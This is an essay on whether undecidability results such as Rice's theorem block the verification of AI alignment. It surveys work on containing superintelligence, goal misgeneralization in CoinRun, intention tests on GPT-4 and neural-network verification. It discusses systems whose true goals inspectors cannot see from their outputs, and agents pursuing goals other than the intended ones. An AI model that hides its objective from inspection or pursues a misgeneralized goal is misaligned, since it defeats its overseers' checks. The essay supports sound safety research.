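The robot can try one input after another until it finds a dangerous one. But if the software is harmless, the search never ends and the engineer stays in custody. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers of such systems to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The robot would then need only a proof checker, and the engineer would have the harder job of writing the proof. In any sound formal system, some harmless software can't be proved harmless, but an honest engineer can choose to write software that she can prove harmless.

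Englert and colleagues also point out that the hard cases may be rare, but that rarity is difficult even to define because the proportion of hard cases depends on how one encodes programs. They worry that a government could cite undecidability to excuse a crime by an autonomous weapon as a "provably unavoidable exception".

Alfonseca and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) apply a similar reduction to superintelligence. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then runs a procedure that harms humans. If running T is itself harmless, as they assume, HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no program can decide for every program and input whether harm will result. They define containing a machine as stopping it when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Containment in this sense requires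 deciding the same question, so they conclude that it is impossible.

HaltHarm is a single program, yet no method can predict for every input whether it will cause harm. Verifying one program at a time therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem. But it is easy to show that HaltHarm is not safe on all inputs, because it causes harm when given a program that halts at once. A developer who required safety on every input would reject it.

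To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. This doesn't make its safety undecidable. Consider a pump controller that runs whatever program its operator types in, but whose last instruction lowers any setting above 1 to 1 whenever the level is above 200. This controller can compute anything that a computer can compute, and its pump has a full-speed setting. It still never returns a forbidden setting, and proving this requires no knowledge of the program it runs. (If that program never halts, the controller never answers, so the specification would also need a deadline or a ruling that silence conforms.)

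Their definition of containment also requires more than safety. A cautious control program could block every action that it can't show to be harmless. This would prevent all harm but also block some harmless actions, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The program might block so much that the machine became useless, but undecidability alone doesn't determine how much it would block.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express any program, and would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The language matters little, since a one-line program in such a language can be trivial to verify. Taking the world as input is a real difficulty, but it would make a specification hard to write even if every question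 about programs were decidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their argument with "busy beavers", the halting machines that write the most symbols for a given number of states. In 2016, the five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and people believed, but could not prove, that about 40 other five-state machines would never halt. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent machine, with far more states, would be even harder to analyse. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a proof checked in the proof assistant Coq. The busy beaver problem is still undecidable in general, but people were able to settle these particular cases.

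Brcic and Yampolskiy list results like these in a table that records whether each has been proved. They give conditions for some results, but mark the impossibility of containment and of verifying robot ethics as proved without qualification. In the text, they warn that implicit assumptions limit where some impossibility theorems apply. They conclude that results of this type "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is true if the guarantee must come from a single method that works for every program, but not for the pump controller's table, where 55 lookups guarantee conformity.

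### Does undecidability make misalignment inevitable?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw the strongest conclusion. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, they claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable, particularly for systems that approach general intelligence. They therefore propose having many agents with different goals keep one another in check.

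If it is undecidable whether AI systems conform to a specification, it can't follow that they inevitably violate it. If every system in a class, such as all those above some level of generality, violated the specification, a program that always returned "no" would be right about all of them, and the question would be decidable. It would also be decidable if only finitely many systems conformed, because the program could contain a list of them. So if conformity is undecidable for a class of systems, infinitely many systems in that class conform.

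The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) concerns a different property, whether an agent's outputs settle as it keeps updating itself. Its proof describes an agent that simulates a program on some input. The agent's outputs keep changing while the simulation runs and become constant once it halts. No program can decide for every simulation whether it halts, so none can decide for every agent whether its outputs will settle.

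But an agent can conform without settling. For example, a pump controller that alternates for ever between settings 0 and 1 always conforms to the specification. Conversely, a controller stuck at setting 3 has settled, but it violates the specification when the level is above 200.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent", but a question that is undecidable for the whole family can still be answerable for individual members. They also conclude from the same proof that steering an AI system is impossible. The pump controller that lowers its own settings is a counterexample, because its engineers control the setting without predicting what the program inside will do.

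They also argue from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that a sufficiently general AI system will meet true statements it can't prove, so it will have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results. But a system can leave a mathematical question open and still conform to its specification. The pump controller doesn't need to know whether there are infinitely many twin primes to stay at setting 0 or 1 when the tank is nearly full.

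The 2026 article also reports experiments in which language models debated ten ethical questions and produced 1,029 comments. Some participants argued provocatively, and open models shifted their opinions more often than proprietary ones. These results are evidence about how easily models influence each other, but they have no bearing on whether misalignment is inevitable. The article's proposed remedy is to have a group of agents keep one another in check, but if undecidability made it impossible to control one agent, it would also make it impossible to ensure that the group did this.

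### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

The most common objection to all these arguments is that developers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues attracted press attention. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of an easily predicted program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. It also compares programs to theorems, since no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

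The same objection comes up in *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a LessWrong forum discussion. The opening post claims that one AI agent can't reliably learn another's properties by studying its source code. One commenter replies that this proves too much, because by the same reasoning nobody could establish any property of any program. Others point to programs that obviously halt and to languages such as Coq, whose checker accepts only programs it can show will halt.

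CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to compute, and developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is weaker for AI agents that write and execute their own code, which Melo and colleagues call the most autonomous kind. Developers would have to limit what that code can affect, as the pump controller's last instruction does. Fox separately objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem doesn't in general cover traits such as being intelligent or contained.

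The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs rebuts the claim that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, but it doesn't show that anyone can find such a proof for the systems developers actually build. Engineers who verify software usually write it to be verified, so they know why each part should work and can base the proof on those reasons. Developers of a neural network instead keep whatever parameters do well in training, and ordinary training doesn't favour models whose conformity to the specification is easy to prove. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

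This is a serious problem, but it doesn't come from Rice's theorem, which doesn't show whether trained models are among the hard cases. Many neural networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. Melo and colleagues point out that conformity is decidable for such networks by trying every input. An input of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, so the difficulty is the amount of computation rather than undecidability.

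Developers also don't have to accept every model that training produces. They could use a verifier that returns "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it returns "yes" or "no", then deploy only models that get a "yes". Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a verifier. However, one that always returned "don't know" would also qualify, so the verifier is only useful if it returns "yes" for some models that people want to use. Whether it would do so for large trained models depends on those models and the available proof methods.

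### A checklist for appeals to the theorem

These questions help to judge any argument that uses Rice's theorem against verifying an AI system.

1. Which programs does the argument cover? The theorem is about all programs. If the claim is about one system or a limited class, the argument needs a further step, such as showing how to build an arbitrary program into a member of that class.
2. Does the property depend only on behaviour? Claims about a system's speed, its internal states or which instructions it runs need a separate proof.
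3. Do some systems in the class have the property while others lack it? An argument that starts from undecidability and concludes that every system is misaligned contradicts itself.
4. Does a system that never answers conform? If the specification doesn't settle this, it is unclear whether a search could find every violation.
5. Does the verifier have to return "yes" or "no" every time? If "don't know" is acceptable, the theorem is no obstacle.
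6. Does the verifier have to find the proof itself? If the developers have to supply one, the verifier only needs to check it.
7. Does the conclusion go beyond "no program gives the right answer for every system"? The theorem alone doesn't show that no system conforms, that nobody can build one that does, or that nobody can prove that a particular system does.

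## Testing a claim about internal goals rather than behaviour

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, and having a particular goal may not be such a property. Two programs can return the same outputs for the same inputs but compute them through different internal processes. So whether a theorem or test is relevant to a claim about an AI system's goals depends on what "goal" means in that claim.

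### The same behaviour for different reasons

Suppose an engineer builds two pump controllers that score each setting and pick the highest-scoring one. Both scores rise with the amount of water delivered, but the first also drops sharply if the tank is likely to overflow, while the second drops with wear on the motor, which has to push harder as the tank fills. If the two controllers pick the same setting at all 256 levels, no test that feeds in levels and records settings can tell them apart, even though only the first takes overflow into account. If someone later fits a sturdier motor and updates the wear figures, the second controller may start running the pump at full speed when the tank is nearly full.

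A property is internal if it can differ between two programs that behave alike. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) calls such programs different "intensional" descriptions of the same "extensional" function. Some internal properties are easy to check, such as whether a program halts within five steps.

The boundary between internal and behavioural properties depends on what counts as behaviour. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states Rice's theorem for the set of inputs that a program accepts. A program can fail to accept an input either by halting with a "no" or by running for ever, so in this version "fails to halt on some input" is an internal property. If running for ever counts as a separate behaviour, "fails to halt on some input" is a behavioural property and Rice's theorem covers it. Treating response time or electricity use as part of the output would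 make those behavioural too.

### Three meanings of "goal"

People who discuss an AI system's goals may mean any of these:

- A stored objective is a part of the program, such as the pump controllers' scores, that the program uses to choose its outputs.
- A behavioural objective is the objective that best explains what the system does, whether or not anything in the program resembles it.
- An intention is an outcome that gives the system a reason for its choice. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the system would have less reason to choose as it does.

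The stored objective is internal and differs between the two pump controllers. The behavioural objective depends only on behaviour, so any fixed method of finding it gives the same result for both. Rice's theorem therefore applies to the behavioural objective. If a given objective best explains the behaviour of some programs but not others, no program can decide, for every program, whether that objective best explains its behaviour.

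Intention is harder to classify as internal or behavioural. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in two ways, one based on what the system believes and values and the other on how it responds to changes in its situation.

### Does Rice's theorem apply to internal traits?

Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* separates properties of functions from traits of machines. A trait is any set of programs, and it can be behavioural or internal. By Fox's version of Rice's theorem, every non-trivial behavioural trait is undecidable, but the theorem does not settle whether internal traits are decidable.

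Fox then extends the result slightly. He divides the programs that have a trait into two parts. The behavioural part contains those whose equivalents all have the trait too, and the internal part contains the rest. If the behavioural part isn't empty and the internal part is finite but not empty, the trait is undecidable.

For example, suppose a controller gets a licence if it conforms to the specification or is one of three exempt old models that violate it. A program that could decide which controllers get a licence could also decide conformity, by returning "no" for the three exempt models and its usual answer for everything else. Conformity is undecidable for arbitrary programs, so licensing is undecidable too.

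Fox argues that several traits people care about in intelligent machines are internal. His main argument concerns speed. A trait is time-bounded if a single computable limit that depends only on input length caps the running time of every program with the trait. Any program can be made to waste time before it answers, so every program with a time-bounded trait has slower equivalents that lack it. A non-trivial time-bounded trait is therefore internal, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

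Fox conjectures that intelligence, superintelligence and morality are all time-bounded. He doubts that people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. A superintelligent machine would have to beat people at bullet chess, where speed matters. The software of a self-driving bus full of children may have less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. Fox argues that a machine which nearly always deliberates for too long isn't moral.

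He treats containment as internal for a different reason. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then return a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. He therefore rejects the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, who judge containment by outputs alone.

These are reasonable points about what the words mean, but they show only that one proof of undecidability fails. A question can remain undecidable even when a time limit takes it outside Rice's theorem. For example, Englert and colleagues' switch software always halts within a guaranteed time, but no program can determine in every case whether it is harmless.

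Fox also suggests that his result about finite internal parts might one day show that morality is undecidable. It can't do so if morality is time-bounded, because every program in the trait then has a slower equivalent outside it, so the behavioural part is empty.

Adding an internal requirement to a list doesn't always make the whole list internal, although Fox claims in a footnote that it does. Suppose one requirement is "conforms to the specification or has an even number of states", and another is "conforms to the specification". The first is internal, but a program meets both exactly when it conforms to the specification, which is a behavioural property. Developers therefore can't rely on adding an internal requirement to avoid Rice's theorem.

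### Undecidable internal properties

A simple example shows that an internal property can be undecidable. A Turing machine works by moving between a finite number of internal states. Consider the property "halts on every input and has an even number of states". Adding a state that the machine never enters changes whether the number is even but leaves the behaviour alone, so the property is internal. For any program p and input x, we can build a machine N in two steps:

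1. Write N so that it ignores its own input and runs p on x.
2. Count N's states. If the number is odd, add a state that N never enters.

N has the property exactly when p halts on x. A program that could decide the property would therefore also decide the halting problem.

Fox gives a different proof that internal traits can be undecidable, but it has a gap. For each number n, he considers the trait of having n states and halting on every input. He supposes that this trait is decidable for every n and wrongly infers that one program decides it for all n at once. If the machines share a fixed set of symbols, only finitely many different machines have n states, so for each n some program decides the trait by containing a finite list of the correct answers. But no single program can produce these lists for every n. Fox also switches from "halts on every input" to "halts on this input" partway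 through the proof. His conclusion is still correct, and the even-number example avoids both problems.

A more important question for AI systems is whether a program ever stops consulting its stored objective. This is undecidable too. Take any p and x, and build a pump controller that has a set of scores and also a plain table listing the highest-scoring setting for each level. Whenever a new level arrives, the controller does the following:

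1. It runs p on x for one more step, unless p has already halted.
2. If p has not halted, it looks up the scores and picks the highest.
3. If p has halted, it ignores the scores and uses the table.

When levels keep arriving forever, the controller stops consulting its scores if and only if p halts on x. A program that could always determine whether the controller stops consulting them would decide the halting problem.

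The controller picks the same settings before and after the switch, so no test of its outputs would reveal the change. Its scores stay in memory, where an inspector would find them and might conclude that they still control the pump. But if the developers later corrected a mistake in the scores, the correction would have no effect.

For any controller whose code reads the scores immediately before every choice and has no other way to choose, an engineer can prove from the code that the controller never stops using the scores.

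### Rice-style theorems for internal properties

Fox concludes that no version of Rice's theorem can prevent a program from deciding whether a machine has all the traits people want. This is too strong, because some versions cover internal properties. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) cites two papers on the subject, Andrea Asperti's *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008) and Moyen and Simonsen's *More intensional versions of Rice's Theorem* (2016).

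One such version follows from the usual proof of Rice's theorem. That proof uses a program N that runs p on x and then runs another program, G, on N's own input. If p halts, N behaves like G but takes longer. The delay is the same for every input, because p always runs on the same x.

Call two programs close if they behave alike and their running times never differ by more than some fixed number of steps. Then no program can decide a non-trivial property that close programs always share. As before, choose a G that differs in this property from a program that runs for ever on every input. N is close to G if p halts on x, and close to the program that runs for ever if p doesn't, so deciding the property would decide the halting problem.

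This version covers "answers every input in polynomial time", meaning that some polynomial in the input's length limits the running time. The property is internal because a program can be made far slower without changing its answers. But adding a fixed delay to a polynomial-time program still leaves it polynomial-time, so close programs always share the property, and it is undecidable. It isn't time-bounded in Fox's sense, since no single limit covers every polynomial. The theorem doesn't cover a strict limit such as a million steps, because even a short delay can push a program over it.

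In the same construction, suppose G uses a stored objective R to make its choices. N contains the whole text of G, including R, whether or not p halts, so an inspector can find R by searching the text. But whether N ever uses R depends on whether p halts. It can therefore be easy to verify that a system contains an objective, while whether the objective guides its choices can be undecidable for arbitrary programs.

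### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

If the code is hard to read, an obvious alternative is to infer the goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little this establishes without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. (This p is different from the arbitrary program above.) A policy π says what the agent does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy completely still has to work out which p and R produced it:

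π = p(R)

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner connects them. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always return π. That explanation looks like cheating, but there is a more awkward one. For any planner p, define its negative as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

It follows that:

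(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational agent that maximises a reward function R behaves exactly like an anti-rational agent that minimises −R. For example, suppose a pump controller at level 230 gives setting 0 a score of 5 and setting 3 a score of −20, and picks the setting with the highest score. Another controller gives them scores of −5 and 20 and picks the lowest. Both choose setting 0.

Observing the agent in more situations cannot show whether it is the rational or the anti-rational one, because the two act alike in every situation. More observation can help only when two goals that have recommended the same actions so far would recommend different ones in other situations.

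When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. A short instruction can turn p and R into −p and −R, so the two explanations are about equally complex.

Some useless explanations are even simpler. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and pairs this with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its complexity is close to the minimum for any explanation of the policy. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would endorse are more complex, because they have to describe human biases in detail.

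They conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions" about, roughly, what counts as rational behaviour or a plausible reward. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. Inferring goals from behaviour can therefore still be reasonable, but anyone who claims to have proved what a system's goal is has to state these assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with people, whose code nobody can read. Developers can at least look inside an AI system. In a pump controller written by hand, they can see both the scores and the instruction to pick the highest or the lowest. Even then, it would be odd to call the controller that picks the lowest anti-rational. Engineers would say it stores penalties and minimises them, which is an ordinary way to write a program.

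A stored table therefore expresses a goal only in combination with the rule that uses it, so a claim about a stored objective should specify both. If an engineer replaced "pick the lowest" with "pick the highest" but kept the table, the controller would run the pump at full speed at level 230. Specifying both is harder for a trained neural network, because nothing in it is labelled as the objective or the rule.

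### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Experiments with a simple video game show how a correct specification can produce the wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

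In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was rewarded for. In one example, the reward function was right, but reaching the coin and moving right earned the same reward in training.

The goal "head for the wall" would have earned the agent the same reward as "move right". To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept going right and passed through it, which supports "move right".

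The network also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. On 950 images from different stages of the game, its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent passed through, yet the agent never stayed there. The critic was the part of the network that most resembled a stored objective, and its estimates suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. The agent's behaviour suggested that the goal was to move right, and neither suggested that it was to reach the coin.

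In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Following either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the choice depended on how the network happened to generalise.

A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

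When Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

However, developers can only vary the features they suspect. Armstrong and colleagues propose having the system itself look for the ambiguity. Their method produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level, and a person chose between them by looking at two images. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is a proprietary product of their company, and they tested it only on this game.

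These agents were tiny by current standards, but OpenAI acknowledges the same risk in training its language models.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by asking whether a goal-directed agent or an arbitrary fixed policy better explains a series of actions. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which always went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Such calculations commonly assume that agents tend to choose actions with higher rewards. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows can't be done without some assumption. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible objectives.

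### Testing intentions by changing the situation

Moving the coin worked as a test because it separated outcomes that had always occurred together. Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing that the car would be destroyed wouldn't change his mind, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

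For the formal version, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The outcomes in Y are candidates for the agent's reasons if:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is fixed as it would be under π

Utility here measures how good a result is by the agent's own standards, and the agent's expectations come from its own beliefs. Y must also be minimal, so that removing any outcome from it breaks the inequality, which keeps side effects out. Using a set allows for several reasons at once. For example, Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition also restricts Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

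This definition distinguishes the two pump controllers at the start of this section. Suppose both switch the pump off at level 230. If a drain prevented any overflow, the first controller would score full speed higher than switching off, because full speed would deliver more water without a penalty. The first controller therefore intends to prevent an overflow when it switches the pump off. The second controller's scores would still penalise full speed for wearing out the motor, so the drain would not change its choice.

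Applying the definition requires knowing what the system values and believes, which developers often don't know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone else guarantees that outcome. They apply this to CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the end keeps running right even when the coin is directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places stops running to the end once it has a coin within reach, so it counts as intending to get the coin.

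Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy for its utility function, whatever anyone changes in its environment, and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. The first condition, called robust optimality, is demanding. A pump controller that receives only the water level has no information about the drain. It will keep the pump off at level 230 as before, so the behavioural test will miss its intention to prevent an overflow. If engineers add an input that reports the drain's state, the first controller can respond to it and the second won't, but the test then detects the difference in their goals through a difference in their behaviour on the larger set of inputs.

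Robust optimality also assumes that the agent is rational, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result. An anti-rational agent with the opposite utility function would respond to every change exactly as the rational agent would.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead.

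A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. Adding a sentence meant to guarantee an outcome can also change how a language model interprets the situation.

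These demonstrations use only a few prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models are robustly optimal. They also admit that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible even in CoinRun. Developers could instead specify a finite list of changes and the response they require to each. If the system always answers by a deadline, they can test the whole list, but the results don't show how it would respond to other changes.

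## Restricting the system until the question can be decided

Developers can restrict the system so that it becomes decidable whether its goals match their specification. They can fix the length of its inputs, limit its running time or memory, check it only over a finite period, or build it only from parts on an approved list. Each restriction either requires more computing time or reduces what the system can do.

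### Fixed input length

Melo and colleagues suggest testing neural networks on every possible input. For a system that accepts only inputs of L bits and always answers, this takes 2ᴸ runs. The table shows how long that takes at a billion runs a second. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

| Input | Possible inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pump level | 256 | under a millionth of a second |
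| Eight levels in a row | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Ten levels in a row | 2⁸⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | about 10⁴⁶⁸² years |

A computer a million times faster would get through the eight levels in about five hours, but the prompt would still take 10⁴⁶⁷⁶ years.

A verifier that can read the program may do much better than one that tries every input. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, concludes that no fast verifier can approve every aligned classifier without also approving some misaligned ones, but the proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the outputs the verifier has seen. The paper gives the example of a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1, returns 1 if x is above a stored threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds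 of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x is between those values, so a tester who tries a limited number of inputs can miss the difference, while a verifier that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05.

### Neural networks of fixed size

Reading a neural network is harder, because no single parameter plays the role of θ. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying such networks is NP-complete, even for simple specifications and inputs within fixed limits.

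Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether some input violates the specification. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no such method exists.

A small network can encode a logic puzzle, which shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle consists of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Finding out whether any assignment meets all the conditions is a standard NP-complete problem. Let the network's inputs be numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and build it as follows:

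1. For each condition, add a unit that detects failure. For the condition above, this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). With inputs of 0 and 1, it gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
2. For each variable x, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
3. Add up all these numbers to get the output.

The output is never negative, and it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the inputs meet every condition. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays above 0 could therefore solve every such puzzle. This network has only one layer of ReLU units, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

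NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical verifiers often do better by checking many inputs at once. Suppose a verifier must prove that a network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound covers infinitely many inputs, but it is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5.

The verifier can then split the inputs into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0, so the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0, and the output is again at most 1. A network with k such units may require up to 2ᵏ cases.

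Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with a more refined way of calculating bounds. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

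A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. The time limits for a set of tasks can total at most six hours. A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for "don't know", so it does better to give up than to guess.

One set of tasks is named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. The gap is wider than the difference in parameters, because a proof about small changes to one image covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, while a claim that a language model conforms to its specification has to cover every prompt.

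Another problem is that many verification algorithms treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues point out that a violation very close to the permitted limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software does the arithmetic. The 2026 organisers ran every claimed violation on one fixed software version, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't show what would happen on another computer. A proof about a deployed network therefore has to account for rounding.

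### Limits on steps and memory

A step limit can have the same effect as a fixed input length. A program that reads at most one symbol per step and always answers within a million steps never reads past the first million symbols. If J has a similar limit, the verifier only has to try inputs up to about that length. With two possible symbols, there are still roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them.

The limit must not grow with the input. It does grow for Englert and colleagues' switch software, and whether that software is harmless is undecidable. Guaranteeing that a system halts does not in general make its alignment decidable. Melo and colleagues write that it does, which is true of the networks they discuss because those also have a fixed input length.

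Limiting a program's memory also makes questions about its behavior decidable. A deterministic program with n bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for longer than 2ⁿ steps, it must return to an earlier state, and then it repeats itself. A verifier can therefore observe everything the program will ever do by running it for that long. However, running that many steps is infeasible even for a program with one kilobyte of memory, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

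Melo and colleagues recognise that a finite number of cases can still be too many to check, and suggest limits closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But checking 2⁸⁰ cases, the number of inputs for ten pump levels, would take 38 million years at a billion a second. Their suggestion of about 2⁵, or 32, final states for specialists to examine by hand is more realistic.

### Language models and agent loops

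Large language models are usually transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers to choose the next token. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single pass needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This is enough to track a few positions in the text, but far less than a general-purpose computer may need. If a widely accepted conjecture about memory is true, a single pass can't determine, for maps of every size, whether one place can be reached from another by one-way streets.

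A single pass therefore can't run arbitrary programs, as the proof of Rice's theorem requires. Verifying it can still be infeasible in practice. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show that it is decidable, but EXPSPACE-complete, whether a transformer that has fixed numerical precision and accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. In the worst case, the memory needed to answer grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is proved, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete problems is still a conjecture.

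The same question is easy to answer for a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states, so one could try to convert the transformer into one. But Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially large. The doubly exponential function 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, for example, passes 10³⁰⁰ at n = 10.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and then making another pass. If the text can grow without limit, the model can use it the way a Turing machine uses its tape. Agarwal cites four papers proving that, under particular conditions, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any program. Agarwal notes that deployed models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, because they have finite precision and a fixed context window, the amount of text they can read at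 once.

Developers also make a model stop after a set number of tokens. Melo and colleagues warn that this protection disappears when the model runs inside an agent. An agent program calls the model repeatedly, carries out its instructions and reports back the results, until the model declares the task finished. Each call ends, but the model may never declare the task finished. For example, a coding agent could alternate forever between two repairs that undo each other. If J judges only the agent's final result, it has nothing to judge in such a run.

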